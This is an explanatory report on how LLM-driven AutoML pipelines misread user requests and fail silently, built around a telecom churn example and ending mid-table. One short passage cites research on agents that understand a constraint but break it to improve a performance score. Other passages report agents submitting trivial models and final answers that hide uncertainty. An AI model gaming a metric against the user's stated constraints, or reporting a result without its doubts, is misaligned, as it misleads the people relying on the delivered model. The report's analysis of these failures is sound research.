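# Instruction-following hallucination in automated machine learning run by language models: how it causes silent failures and how to contain them

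## How these pipelines work and how a misread request goes unnoticed

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that chooses and tunes the steps of building a prediction model with little human work. A prediction model learns from past cases, such as customer records that show who later left, and then estimates the answer for new ones. A pipeline is the ordered series of steps that leads from raw records to a model in daily use. The steps are cleaning the data, converting it into a form that a learning algorithm accepts, choosing the algorithm, setting its adjustable options (hyperparameters), training the model, measuring how well it predicts, and installing it where other software can call it.

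Older AutoML tools such as Auto-sklearn, AutoGluon and FLAML treat most of this work as a search over predefined configuration spaces, according to *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do machine learning research. The user supplies a table, names the column to predict (the target) and picks a metric, the number used to rank candidate pipelines. The tool trains many pipelines from a fixed menu and keeps the best. Because the tool does not interpret the user's goal, a wrong target column is the user's own mistake, and anyone can see it in the settings.

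But getting those settings right takes some expertise. In *AutoML in the Age of Large Language Models*, Tornede, Deng and colleagues (2023) noted that most AutoML tools require coding or at least some technical understanding, and that even choosing a metric can be too hard for a non-expert. They proposed a chatbot that asks users what they need and configures the tool in the background. They also warned that the chatbot could configure the tool wrongly.

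### Translators and programmers

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, including code. It can handle the request in two ways.

A language model can act as a translator, turning the user's sentences into calls to an existing AutoML library. Yao, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Evaluation of large language model-driven AutoML in data and model management*, call this approach "LLM-as-Translator". Their prototype builds on AutoM3L and splits the work among five language-model modules, one each for recognising the type of data, preparing it, selecting a ready-made model, assembling the pipeline and tuning the hyperparameters. A translator can only use the options the library offers, so its typical error is a valid call with the wrong contents, or a standard option in place of an unusual one that the user wanted.

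The alternative is a programmer, which writes the whole pipeline as code. *AutoML-GPT* (Tsai, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) is an early example with two agents, which are language models that can use tools and act on the results. A reasoning agent interprets the request and plans the work, and a coding agent reads documentation, writes code and runs it. More recent systems, including *AutoML-Agent* (Trirat, Jeong and Hwang, 2025) and *MLZero* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025), use several agents to cover the pipeline from end to end.

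According to *iML* (2026), a system that relies on a library produces code that runs reliably, but it can explore only the solutions that the library supports. Free-form code removes that limit but gives the language model far more room to invent. It also matters whether the system can run the code it writes. *Agentomics-ML* (2025) contrasts language models that produce a block of training code in one go, which a person must then run and correct, with agents that run the code and revise it themselves.

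One system can also combine the two designs. In *LightAutoDS-Tab* (2025), a language model first reads the request and answers with a single word, which determines whether the rest of the pipeline uses one of two AutoML libraries or neither. The model is instructed to assume that the user doesn't want an AutoML tool if the request is general and doesn't name one.

### One request and seven steps

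Suppose a manager at a telecom company uploads a table of customer records and types a request for a model that flags customers likely to cancel next month. The model must find at least 80% of them, answer within 50 milliseconds, run as a web service and not use postcode.

This request is the first step. The second step turns it into a specification with explicit, checkable fields such as target, metric, data split, constraints and form of delivery. The survey *Large Language Models for Constructing and Optimizing Machine Learning Workflows* (Gu, You and colleagues, 2024) puts the specification at the start of the workflow, and all later steps take it as given. The user fills in these fields in older tools, but here the language model does. Sometimes the model never writes them down, so they exist only as implicit choices in the code.

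Third, the system plans which columns to use, which algorithms to try, and in what order. A sound plan needs facts about the table, which the system can get by data profiling, which means running code on the dataset to measure its columns, types, missing values and distributions. Profiling is one form of grounding, which means tying what the language model writes to something observed, such as the data files, library documentation or an execution log. Some systems save time with simulated execution, where they ask the language model to predict what a step would return instead of running it.

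The fourth step, data preparation, cleans the records and sets some aside for testing. Data leakage often occurs at this step, meaning that the model is trained on information that will not be available when it makes real predictions. Each step passes its output to the next, and an interface contract states the form of data that one step must deliver and the next can rely on. The system then trains the model. If the training code crashes, many systems enter a repair loop, which sends the failing code and its error message back to the language model for correction.

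The sixth step is evaluation. A sound evaluation tests the trained model on held-out data, which the pipeline could not see while building the model. The language model usually writes up the result for the user. The last step is deployment, which for the telecom manager means converting the trained model into a form that runs fast enough and wrapping it in a web service.

### What counts as a hallucination here

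An instruction-following hallucination is a plan, piece of code or report from a language model that departs from the user's request or contains content that neither the request nor the data supports. Researchers have not agreed on a name for this, or on how to classify hallucinations in general. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) polled 24 first authors of papers on the subject, and most preferred to classify hallucinations by their cause rather than by where the error appears.

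The most common division for machine learning workflows is the one in the survey by Gu and colleagues, who took it from Huang et al. (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. It has two branches. A factuality hallucination contradicts or embroiders facts about the world. A language model may recommend an outdated algorithm, for example. A faithfulness hallucination departs from what the user supplied, or from the model's own earlier output, and has three forms:

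- Instruction inconsistency: the output departs from the user's directive. In Huang et al.'s example the user asks for a Spanish translation of a question and the model answers the question. Gu and colleagues cite agents that changed a machine learning pipeline against the original task specification.
- Context inconsistency: the output conflicts with material the user provided. A plan that describes a half-empty column as complete would qualify.
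- Logical inconsistency: the output contradicts itself, as when a report states that the model ignores postcode and the code beside it reads the postcode column.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) still sorts its test cases by this scheme. *HAD* (2025) further divides instruction inconsistency into output that performs a different type of task and output that performs the right task but misses a requirement. For the telecom request, a forecast of total cancellations would be the first kind of failure, since the manager wants individual customers flagged. A flagging model that takes 200 milliseconds would be the second kind.

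Instruction-following hallucination is a broader term than instruction inconsistency, and it is more useful for pipelines because one kind of hallucination can lead to another at later stages. A false assumption about a column, for example, starts as a context inconsistency in the plan and results in a deployed model that does not do what the manager asked.

Instruction-following hallucination differs from an ordinary bug, which is code that fails to do what its writer meant. A hallucinated step can be working code that does something the user didn't ask for, so a reviewer who sees only the code may find nothing wrong with it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in coding assistants, lists disregard of a user's explicit constraint separately from code defects such as dead code or hard-wired assumptions about the computer. Some other hallucinations are easy to notice,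 such as a call to a library function that does not exist, which will normally crash at once.

An ambiguous request differs from a misread one because its wording allows more than one reading. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference using the set of all reasonable readings of a prompt together with its dataset. If the set has one member and the system builds something else, the system has misread the request. If the set has several, the system should ask. "Does not use postcode" comes fairly close to having only one reasonable reading, whereas "next month" could mean the next calendar month or the next thirty days.

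Their benchmark creates the second case on purpose. In a task on bicycle rentals, they renamed the target column, added a decoy column with the same spread of values, and changed the instruction to ask for a prediction of the "value" instead of the count. Across 51 such tasks, five models submitted predictions for the wrong column in 39% to 63% of runs, and their final answers mentioned doubt about which column was meant at most 4% of the time. Because the tasks are artificial, these figures show that the weakness exists but are weak evidence of how often real requests trigger it.

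The third related problem is deliberate gaming of a score. Huang et al. restrict instruction inconsistency to "unintentional misalignment" with what the user asked. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) instead studies agents that understand a constraint and break it to improve a performance figure. The delivered model may look the same in both cases, and checking it can catch either problem, but the remedies differ. A clearer specification helps if the system misread the postcode rule, but not if it understood the rule and ignored it.

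### Why nothing sounds an alarm

A silent failure is a run that ends without an error message but delivers something other than what the user asked for. Morabito and Wu (2025), in *When the Code Autopilot Breaks*, found such failures in language-model pipelines for small devices, and standard validation often missed them. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes the same pattern in single calls to outside software, where a reply looks successful but does not answer the query.

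A pipeline usually checks whether its code ran to the end and whether it produced a score. The first check depends on the code and the machine, and the second depends on the code, the data and the metric. Neither check uses the request, so both would still have passed if the manager had asked for a model based on postcode alone and the language model had written the same code.

A high score doesn't show that the model predicts the right target, because the evaluation code follows from the same reading of the request as the training code. If the specification names the wrong target, the test also compares predictions with that target, and a model that predicts it accurately scores well. Stoisser and colleagues could expose the error because their benchmark separately scored predictions against the intended column, a check the telecom manager doesn't have. Runs that predicted the intended column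 scored close to the level of the unambiguous tasks, while scores for runs that predicted the decoy collapsed.

In a study of software repair, *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models try to fix 50 real bugs in Python projects, five times each, and compared how often a model submitted a fix with how often the fix passed the project's tests. GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run, and 44% of its fixes passed. On 19 of the 50 bugs, all five of its fixes failed, a pattern that Mehta calls silent semantic failure. The wrong fixes for one bug also resembled each other much more than fixes for unrelated bugs did, which Mehta interprets as the same misinterpretation repeated. Some of that similarity may have another cause, since two attempts at one bug tend to touch the same files whatever the model has understood. Still, the repeated failures show that running a pipeline several times and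 looking for agreement is a poor safeguard. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study.

Requests with several conditions are harder to follow in full. *ANCHOR* (2026) tested coding agents on tasks with explicit engineering constraints. The best configuration satisfied 70.1% of the individual constraints but met all of them in only 19.0% of tasks. The telecom request has five conditions, and a pipeline that meets only four still finishes and reports a score.

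The table gives one possible silent departure for each step of the telecom pipeline.

| Step | Possible silent departure |
|---|---|
| Request | The system shortens a long conversation and loses the ban on postcode |
| Specification | "Finds at least 80% of them" becomes "80% accuracy" |
| Plan | The plan treats a column of past cancellations as if it marked next month's |
| Data preparation | The code deletes the postcode column but keeps a copy under another name |
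| Training | The model learns from a closing fee that appears only after a customer has left |
| Evaluation | The report gives the share of leavers found among customers from the training data |
| Deployment | The web service answers in time because it never runs the model |

### Why the user may not notice

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers eight weeks of incidents in a working agent system. Thousands of tests and hundreds of other checks had prevented none of the new kinds of failure, and the best detector was a person reading the system's output. That output was prose, and nobody can read a trained classifier in the same way. The manager sees a web address, a score and a fluent summary, and the summary comes from the same language model that may have misread the request.

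Using the model will not quickly reveal the problem either. A model that exactly meets the 80% condition still misses one in five customers who leave, so a single missed cancellation does not show that the model fails the condition. Finding that out requires counting the share of leavers the model caught across many customers and checking it against the original wording of the request.

Fluent text may make the problem worse. Tornede and colleagues warned that laypeople might place a lot of trust in results they get through conversation, even when the model does not suit their problem at all. Gu and colleagues expected textual explanations to create a false sense of security, because users would believe the model was fully optimised without knowing the assumptions behind it. Both groups argued that these effects are plausible but did not measure them.

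The user study by Yao and colleagues comes closer to real use, but it scored accuracy, time and satisfaction, not whether the finished model matched what the participant had asked for. Fifteen participants built an image classifier and a text classifier twice, once through the conversational prototype and once by programming with AutoGluon. With the prototype, the average time for the image task fell from 17.3 to 8.5 minutes, and 14 of the 15 participants reached higher accuracy. The researchers set the tasks, which left little room for participants to add their own conditions.

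The study's limitations include an incident that may not show up in those scores. A participant asked the system to vary the training images in three ways: a rotation of 15 degrees, a colour change with exact values, and a particular kind of noise. The system applied the rotation but used a simpler generic scheme for the rest. That substitution can't be detected from an accuracy figure. Eleven of the fifteen participants were familiar with Python, so they were better placed than the telecom manager to spot it.

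## Turning the request into a specification that can be checked

A colleague could start work from the telecom manager's request as written, but a program that checks the finished model needs the request broken into separate values, because it can only compare such values with the data, the code and the running service.

Systems usually store those values in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values, such as a field called "max_response_ms" with the value 50. The language model receives the request and a schema, which lists the fields and the kind of value each accepts, and returns the completed fields. The survey *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) describes ambiguous instructions as particularly harmful in multi-stage workflows, because an early misreading carries through to later steps.

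A correct specification for the telecom request would look like this, with the words that support each field:

| Field | Value | Words in the request |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A yes-or-no flag for each customer | "flags customers" |
| Target | Whether the customer cancels next month | "likely to cancel next month" |
| Minimum performance | Recall of at least 0.80 | "find at least 80% of them" |
| Response time | At most 50 milliseconds | "answer within 50 milliseconds" |
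| Delivery | Web service | "Run it as a web service" |
| Excluded data | Postcode, including copies under other names | "Do not use postcode" |
| Exact period | Open: the next calendar month or the next 30 days | None |
| Target column | Open until the system has inspected the table | None |
| Limit on false alarms | Open | None |
| Data split | Proposed: train on earlier months, test on the latest | None |

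Recall is the share of actual leavers that the model flags. The missing limit on false alarms is a serious gap, because a model that flags every customer would satisfy the manager's condition with 100% recall but be useless. Even the supported rows require some interpretation. For example, if the table has a sales region that the company works out from postcode, the manager might want to exclude it too, or might not have thought about it.

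### How a field goes wrong

A constraint can drop out of the specification if the schema has no field for it. If the schema has fields for target, metric, response time and delivery but none for excluded data, the language model has nowhere to put the ban on postcode, yet it still returns complete JSON. Adding the field only partly solves this. It has to be optional because many users exclude nothing, so if the language model leaves out a ban, the result looks the same as one for a request without a ban. *AutoMMLab* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that produces computer vision models from written requests, and its format also allows any value to be empty or "none".

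The language model can also fill a gap in the request with an unmarked default. For the telecom request, it might interpret "next month" as the next 30 days, or split the customers at random instead of by date. Either default may be defensible, but unless the JSON records where each value came from, nobody can tell which values came from the manager and which the language model filled in.

Stoisser and colleagues tested this kind of gap in the second half of their benchmark by removing only the metric from 61 competition tasks. One task asks for a model that spots cacti in aerial photographs. The original instructions name a metric that rewards ranking the photographs by probability. The edited version mentions only a standard evaluation procedure, so the agent has to guess whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no labels. Across five agents, 16% to 62% of runs ended in a silent failure.

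That range mixes two problems. In 5% to 18% of runs, the agent built a real model for a different objective, and in 8% to 49% it submitted something like a constant prediction or a copied baseline. When the agents could ask one question before starting, they almost never pursued the wrong objective, but four of the five made trivial submissions about as often as before. The missing metric probably didn't cause most of those submissions, so 5% to 18% is the better estimate of how often an unannounced default leads to the wrong objective in these tasks.

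Finally, a field can hold a valid value that means the wrong thing. The language model might read the manager's 80% as a cut-off and store an instruction to flag only customers whose estimated chance of leaving is at least 0.80. That setting would be reasonable in another project, but here it would probably miss most of the customers who leave, because few are that likely to leave in any given month.

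### How accurately language models fill in the fields

Yang and colleagues measured this step separately from the rest of their pipeline. Five computer vision researchers wrote 80 requests, 20 for each of four tasks. The benchmark pairs each request with the correct JSON, whose fields cover the data, the model (including limits on its size and speed) and the deployment. Yang and colleagues then compared the share of fields each language model got right with the share of requests it got entirely right.

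| Language model | Fields correct | Requests with every field correct |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 77.8% | 0% |
| PaLM2 | 94.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4 | 96.5% | 80.0% |
| RU-LLaMA | 98.2% | 86.3% |

RU-LLaMA is a small model that the researchers trained for this one job. They wrote example requests with matching JSON, had GPT-4 generate more, and had annotators correct the results.

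The second column is the one that matters to a user, and it can't be calculated from the first. The published averages imply nine scored fields per request, or 720 in total. GPT-4 got about 25 of them wrong and GPT-3.5-turbo about 27. But GPT-4's errors were more often in the same request, so they affected 16 requests, while GPT-3.5-turbo's affected 22. If errors were independent, a field accuracy of 96.5% across nine fields would leave 0.965⁹, or about 73%, of requests fully correct.

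These language models are several generations old, and current ones would probably do better. But specialists wrote the requests and the scoring accepted approximate matches, so the test was easier in some ways than handling a request from a telecom manager. The test also checked only whether the fields were right, and much can still go wrong after a correct specification. In a separate test of the whole pipeline, each finished model scored 0 if it failed, 1 if it ran but might not meet every requirement, and 2 if it matched the request. GPT-4 scored 87 of 160 points when it both parsed the requests and chose the training settings, while the researchers' own specialised models scored 112.

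The language a user writes in also seems a likely source of misreadings. Trofimova, Shamina and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ML2B* by translating the descriptions of 35 machine learning competitions from English into 13 other languages, with bilingual researchers checking the translations. They ran four combinations of language model and agent software on 15 of the competitions, three times in each of the 14 languages, for 2,520 runs.

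English had no consistent advantage. When GPT-OSS-120b ran in the AIDE agent framework, 87% of the English runs passed, compared with 96% in Italian and 67% in Ukrainian. GPT-4.1-mini passed 60% of its runs in English and 71% in Japanese. Each percentage is based on only 45 runs, so a ten-point gap could easily be chance. Trofimova and colleagues found that the effect of translation varied more with the task than with the language, and was larger for tasks with many columns or specialised vocabulary. However, 15 tasks are few for that kind of analysis.

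They concluded that the main bottleneck was following the pipeline's instructions, not understanding the language. The generated code changed the names or inputs of required functions despite explicit instructions, or loaded data files itself instead of using the data it received. These departures are easy to catch because the grading program cannot run the code as required, whereas code that violated the postcode rule would still run. The test also left out part of the telecom problem. The metric had its own untranslated field, so the language models did not have to extract it from a sentence in Polish or Kazakh.

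The same researchers offer some evidence that structure helps. They ran DeepSeek-Reasoner on ten tasks, three times each with their own short structured descriptions and three times each with the longer ones from an older benchmark, MLE-bench. All 30 runs with structured descriptions passed, while five tasks had one failed run each with the longer descriptions. Scores improved on only five tasks, so the structure made the pipeline more reliable but not clearly better at prediction.

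### How AutoML-Agent checks a request

AutoML-Agent, one of the systems that cover the whole pipeline, checks the request before it plans anything. According to Trirat and colleagues, it proceeds as follows:

1. The Agent Manager, a language model that coordinates the others, decides whether the user's instruction is valid. If not, it asks the user for clarification.
2. The Prompt Agent converts a valid instruction into JSON.
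3. The Agent Manager uses the JSON to retrieve outside knowledge and write several alternative plans.
4. The system divides each plan into smaller tasks for a Data Agent and a Model Agent, which use simulated execution to predict the results.
5. The Agent Manager selects the best plan, and the Operation Agent writes the real code, runs it and fixes errors.

The validity decision in the first step is the first of three checks. The second compares the results from the Data Agent and the Model Agent with the user's requirements before the system commits to a plan, and the third covers the code that the Operation Agent produces.

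The request check can stop an instruction that is incomprehensible or unrelated to machine learning. It is less suited to catching the gaps in the telecom request, which is a valid instruction. The check also comes before any work on the data, so it can't reveal that either of two columns in the table could be the target. When the check on results takes place, the results are still a language model's predictions, so the check can approve a response time of 40 milliseconds that nobody has measured. Le and colleagues (2026), who developed iML, also criticise this reliance on text-based analysis, because the plan can fail once the system runs real code.

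Trirat and colleagues tested the system on seven kinds of task with fourteen datasets and reported a higher success rate than earlier methods, but their abstract gives no figures. A third-party summary of the paper gives a success rate of 87.1% for requests with user constraints, compared with 50.7% for GPT-4 and 37.5% for DS-Agent, an agent that draws on solutions to earlier tasks. These numbers are secondhand and therefore provisional. The summary also gives no comparable rates for requests without constraints, which would help show how much of the failure the constraints cause.

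Success here means that the code runs and complies with the request. This measure does not test ambiguity much, because Trirat and colleagues chose datasets with a known task type and a fixed metric, such as accuracy for sorting butterfly photographs. A system could do very well on these datasets and still choose the wrong column when two columns in a table could fit the request.

The researchers also ran an ablation, removing parts of the system to see what each contributes. In their conference slides, they report that dividing up the plans and verifying the results both helped, compared with a version that only retrieved knowledge and planned. The ablation treats verification as one component, so it doesn't show whether the request check helped. They list the overhead of planning and repeated verification as a limitation, and note that language models can still produce incorrect code, which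 leads to many rounds of revision. Trirat and colleagues first posted the paper in October 2024, so the comparison with GPT-4 is weak evidence about current language models.

### What a schema check can establish

Once the request is in JSON, an ordinary program can check it against the schema quickly and get the same answer every time. The program can confirm that every required field, including the target, has a value, that the response time is a positive number, and that the metric is supported. If it has the table's header, it can also confirm that the target column exists, which would catch a misspelt name.

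A schema check can't establish that a field means what the user meant. Suppose one version of the telecom specification sets a minimum recall of 0.80, another a minimum accuracy of 0.80, and a third a cut-off probability of 0.80. If the schema allows all three settings, all three versions pass. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in a system that plans and carries out users' requests with software tools: a reply can have the right format and still contain false statements. Benchmarks have begun to score format separately. *Towards Adaptive ML Benchmarks* (2025), which presents 150 AutoML tasks, gives agents one score for compliance with the output format and another for adherence to constraints.

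A stronger check would require evidence for each field. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, a language model that judges whether an operation is complete must cite the entries in the execution record that support its answer. A program then looks up each cited entry. If any entry doesn't exist, the operation does not count as complete.

The same idea would work for a specification. Each field would carry either a quotation from the request or the label "default", and a program would check that each quotation appears in the request. This would expose invented quotations and show which values are defaults. The program could also look for parts of the request that no field quotes, which would expose dropped constraints. For example, if no field in the JSON quotes "Do not use postcode", the program can stop and show the manager that sentence.

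Neither search would find the cut-off error, because the language model can quote "at least 80% of them" beside the wrong setting. The person who wrote the request is the best judge of what it means. A second language model might catch some cases by comparing the quotation with the field, but it could also share the misreading, just as the repeated fixes in Mehta's study of software repair tended to go wrong in the same way.

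### Asking, assuming or refusing

When a specification has a gap, the system can ask the user, choose a value and announce it, or decline to continue. The right response depends largely on what happens if the system guesses wrong. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) uses a benchmark that sorts missing information into three classes. Outcome-critical gaps make the task fail, divergent gaps lead to a valid result that the user did not intend, and benign gaps do no harm.

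For the telecom request, the target column is outcome-critical if no column in the table could serve as the target, and divergent if two columns are plausible. The choice of web framework is probably benign. Divergent gaps deserve the most attention because they produce silent failures, whereas a pipeline that lacks something essential will often crash, so someone has to investigate.

Asking works well when the system can identify what to ask. Stoisser and colleagues let their agents inspect the data and then put one question of fewer than 50 words to a language model that had the answer. In tasks with two possible target columns, the share of runs that predicted the intended one rose from 26–55% to 71–96%. Real users would be less helpful, since they may answer slowly or not know the answer, and one question may not be enough. The researchers present the results as an upper bound on how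 much this kind of question can help.

The agents were much worse at recognising when they needed to ask. When told to ask sparingly, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked questions about 94% of the tasks with an ambiguous target and none of the clear ones, which is close to ideal. But under the same instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked questions in only 5% of the tasks with a missing metric, and GPT-5.4 asked in none. More permissive instructions produced unnecessary questions about clear tasks. On clear tasks in the target half of the benchmark, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions were about style. No combination of language model and instructions was reliable in both halves.

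The language model therefore shouldn't decide when to ask the user for clarification. A pipeline can instead keep a fixed list of fields where a wrong guess changes the result, such as target, metric, period and excluded data, and ask whenever nothing in the request's wording supports a value for one of them. This rule will miss gaps in fields left off the list, but it doesn't depend on the language model detecting its own uncertainty.

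The questions also need to be specific. For a request to "analyze sales trends", the survey *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* suggests asking about the period, the basis for comparison and the purpose of the analysis. The telecom manager could easily answer "Do you mean the next calendar month or the next 30 days?", but "Which metric would you prefer?" leaves the choice to someone who may not know what a metric is.

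Sometimes a request contains a contradiction instead of a gap. If the manager had also written "use every column in the table", the system could not obey both that sentence and the ban on postcode. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how systems handle gaps and contradictions in conversations about scientific computing. It scores the final specification separately from the conversation that produced it, which makes sense because a system can ask a good question and then record the answer incorrectly.

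Researchers also need a consistent definition of asking. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts only an explicit request to the user for information, approval or permission that the task requires. Private doubts in the agent's reasoning don't count, nor does stopping without an answer. To estimate the value of a question, the benchmark uses this formula:

Adjusted outcome = (1 − C) × Y + C × F

C is 1 if the run asked for clarification and 0 otherwise, Y is the run's actual outcome, and F is the average outcome of three runs with complete instructions. A run that asked therefore receives the score it would probably have earned with full information. This is generous because it assumes that the question elicited all the missing information. *AM-Bench* also records "noncompliant completion", in which a run finishes without meeting the requirements, which is close to what this report means by a silent failure.

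Assuming a value and announcing it takes less of the user's time, and suits benign gaps and choices that are easy to reverse. The telecom system could propose a split by date and proceed, as long as the manager can see the choice. However, a language model may not announce its assumptions reliably. When Stoisser and colleagues' agents chose between two target columns, their final answers almost never mentioned any doubt. If each field filled by default is labelled as such, ordinary code can compile the list of assumptions, so the announcement doesn't depend on what the language model mentions.

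The system should refuse when no acceptable model is possible. Suppose the manager's table contains only current customers and no record of past cancellations. The system can't learn from this table who leaves, and it should report this. If it tries to finish anyway, it might invent a target, for example by treating customers who rarely make calls as if they had cancelled.

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested agents in comparable situations, but with websites and software projects instead of prediction tasks. They ran agents until a problem appeared and saved everything the agent had seen by then. To compare language models fairly, they gave each one the same saved record and asked for the next action. A separate language model, o4-mini, judged whether the action was faithful, incomplete or a hallucination. An incomplete action neither invents anything nor reports the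 problem, as when the agent keeps searching.

Two of the situations are relevant to the telecom request. In one, the instructions turn out to be ambiguous, incomplete or misleading once the agent starts work. In the other, the goal cannot be reached. Among the eleven language models with complete results, hallucination rates ranged from 20% to 49% for the flawed instructions and from 41% to 65% for the unreachable goals. GPT-4o hallucinated in 35% and 59% of cases, respectively. Zhang and colleagues observed that agents often assumed that a missing item, such as a button on the page, was there.

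The exact rates are uncertain. The judge agreed with human annotators on about 76% of a sample of 160 cases, the tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and an agent that takes one bad step might recover later. But the gap between the two situations suggests that a system is less likely to report an impossible request than to handle a flawed one properly. A pipeline should test for the most obvious impossibilities, such as a target column with only one value, rather than rely on the language model to report them.

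### Reading the specification back to the user

Before training starts, the system can show the manager the specification and ask for approval. This is the most direct defence against a field with the wrong meaning, but only if the manager can understand the specification. A manager who has just typed "80%" may approve "Threshold: 0.80", but would have a better chance of objecting to "The model will flag only customers whose estimated chance of leaving is at least 80%". The correct version would be: "Of every 100 customers who cancel, the model should flag at least 80. You have not limited how many loyal customers it may flag by mistake."

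Examples help clarify dates. If today is 10 June, the system could ask whether a customer who cancels on 5 July should count, and whether one who cancels on 25 July should. Under the 30-day reading only the first counts, while under the calendar-month reading both do. The manager can answer without knowing how the system defines a target.

If a language model summarises the JSON, it may describe what the manager asked for instead of what the fields contain, and the manager would then approve a description that doesn't match the specification. A fixed template avoids this by inserting each value into a prepared sentence. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* uses a related method as a fallback. When the language model's final reply has an invalid format, the system replaces it with a summary that ordinary code generates from the records.

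Dropped constraints are harder for a reader to spot because the read-back doesn't mention them. The manager would have to remember the postcode rule and notice that it is missing. Showing the original request beside the read-back, with any unused words highlighted, makes the omission much easier to spot.

The main drawback of the read-back is that it takes the user's attention. A ten-line specification might take a few minutes to read, and the manager must read it back again if a later step changes one of the fields. The read-back also prevents the pipeline from running unattended. Users who have approved many correct specifications may stop reading them carefully, and the step then adds delay but little protection. Limiting the read-back to fields that would change the result, with defaults at the top, should reduce that risk.

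A few minutes is not much compared with a wasted run. Stoisser and colleagues gave each agent up to two hours for tasks with an ambiguous target and up to 24 hours for tasks with a missing metric. An agent working from a wrong specification can waste all of that time, and the company loses more if it then acts on the model's predictions.

The read-back is also more useful once the system has looked at the table, because it can then name the column it would predict and show a few of the values. The manager may recognise at once that the column records last year's cancellations. If the system asks for approval before looking at the table, it can only rephrase the manager's request.

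## Planning from measured data and software that exists

Some systems run code on the data before planning and plan from the results, while AutoML-Agent relies on simulated execution. Checking the data first matters because a plan based on a false assumption about it can still lead to code that runs.

### Predicting results instead of running code

In the simulated execution designed by Trirat and colleagues, the Data Agent and the Model Agent describe in text what their parts of a plan would produce. For the telecom request, the Data Agent might describe a clean table with 10,000 rows and no missing values, and the Model Agent might rank three algorithms by how well each would identify customers who will leave.

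The argument for this method is speed. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) states that a single run can take up to nine hours on MLE-bench, a set of 75 Kaggle competitions. Running five plans could take almost two days, while a language model can describe five results in minutes. Trirat and colleagues report that AutoML-Agent was about eight times faster than SELA, a search method that trains the candidates it compares, and that its results were similar or better.

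That comparison used six tables with 700 to about 86,000 training rows. Training on tables of that size usually takes seconds or minutes, so the comparison provides little evidence of how accurate the predictions would be on tasks where a run takes hours, which is where skipping runs would save the most time.

The weakness is that the language model predicts from what such tables usually contain. Many customer tables have a column for contract type, but a plan that relies on one will fail if the manager's table lacks it. When Le and colleagues switched off the runtime checks in their system, iML, the agents made this kind of error, referring to columns that did not exist and to arrays with incompatible shapes.

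Those errors normally crash the code, so the repair loop at least receives an error message. A wrong belief about the values in a column is more dangerous because it may not cause an error. Suppose the Data Agent predicts that about half the customers in the table have cancelled, when in fact 2% have. A plan based on that belief could reasonably use accuracy as the tuning metric. A model that flags nobody would then score 98%.

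Predictions are more trustworthy when results from real runs constrain them. In *AutoAdapt*, Sinha, Bastos and colleagues (2026) address the related problem of choosing training settings when adapting a language model to a specialised field. They warn that a language model is prone to hallucinate when it predicts how well untested settings will perform. Their system combines the language model's predictions with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a curve to measured results and estimates the uncertainty everywhere else. Across ten tasks, the system's accuracy was on average 25% higher, in relative terms, than that of earlier AutoML systems. That figure is for the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the fitted curve.

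### Planning from a data profile

iML is the main alternative to planning by simulation. Its Profiling Agent runs two kinds of code on the raw data, a fixed profiling tool and extra code that a language model writes for the task. For the telecom table, the resulting profile would show the 2% cancellation rate before anyone chose a metric.

A Guideline Agent uses the profile, a summary of the request and background knowledge from the web to write a blueprint that covers preprocessing, choice of model, training and evaluation. One agent writes the preprocessing code from the blueprint. Another writes the modelling code in up to three versions: a traditional algorithm, an adapted pretrained model and a neural network designed for the task. The system joins the preprocessing and modelling code, runs it on the data, and keeps the version with the best validation score.

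On average, a finished model took about 3.5 hours and cost $0.20 in language-model fees. The blueprint took six minutes, so looking at the data before planning adds little time. Running, checking and debugging the assembled pipeline took 85% of the time, and AutoML-Agent also has to execute the plan it finally selects.

A profile shows what a table contains but not what the contents mean. If the telecom company records unknown charges as 0, the profile will report no missing values. The profile can count the letters A and C in a status column, but it won't show whether C stands for "current" or "cancelled". The language model's profiling code can also accurately measure the wrong thing, such as total cancellations over the table's whole history when the plan needs a monthly rate.

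A profile does not guarantee a sound blueprint either. Le and colleagues published a simplified example from a competition on how quickly shelter pets find a home, which combines a table, photographs and written descriptions. The blueprint sensibly has the coding agent save each pet's identifier for the submission file but keep it out of the model's inputs. However, it rescales the numeric columns in step seven, before dividing the data into training and validation sets in step eight. The published code therefore rescales the data using averages that include the validation rows, which is a mild form of data leakage. The effect on the score is usually small, but checking the code against the blueprint would not have revealed the leakage, because the code followed the blueprint exactly.

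### What an interface contract can guarantee

Because different agents write the preprocessing and modelling code, each has to rely on assumptions about the other's work. iML's Guideline Agent writes these down in an interface contract before coding starts. For the preprocessing code, the contract is a postcondition, Q, which must be true of the data it delivers. For the modelling code, it is a precondition, R, which must be true of the data it receives. If X is the table of inputs and y is the list of correct answers, the two pieces of code fit together when

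Q(X, y) ⇒ R(X, y)

In words, any data that satisfies Q must also satisfy R.

Suppose the telecom table has 10,000 rows and five columns: postcode, plan type (basic, standard or premium), months as a customer, monthly charge (with 200 values missing) and whether the customer cancelled (0 or 1). The preprocessing code removes postcode, fills in the missing charges, and turns plan type into three columns of zeros and ones, one for each plan. It also moves the cancellation column into y. X now has five columns, and the conditions could be:

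- Q: X is a 10,000 × 5 array of numbers with no missing values, and y has 10,000 values, each 0 or 1.
- R: X has five numeric columns with no missing values, y contains only 0 and 1, and X has as many rows as y has values.

Q implies R here. Without its condition on missing values, Q would not imply R, even if this month's data had no gaps. The table shows how a check against these conditions would treat several versions of the data.

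| What the preprocessing code delivers | Result of the check |
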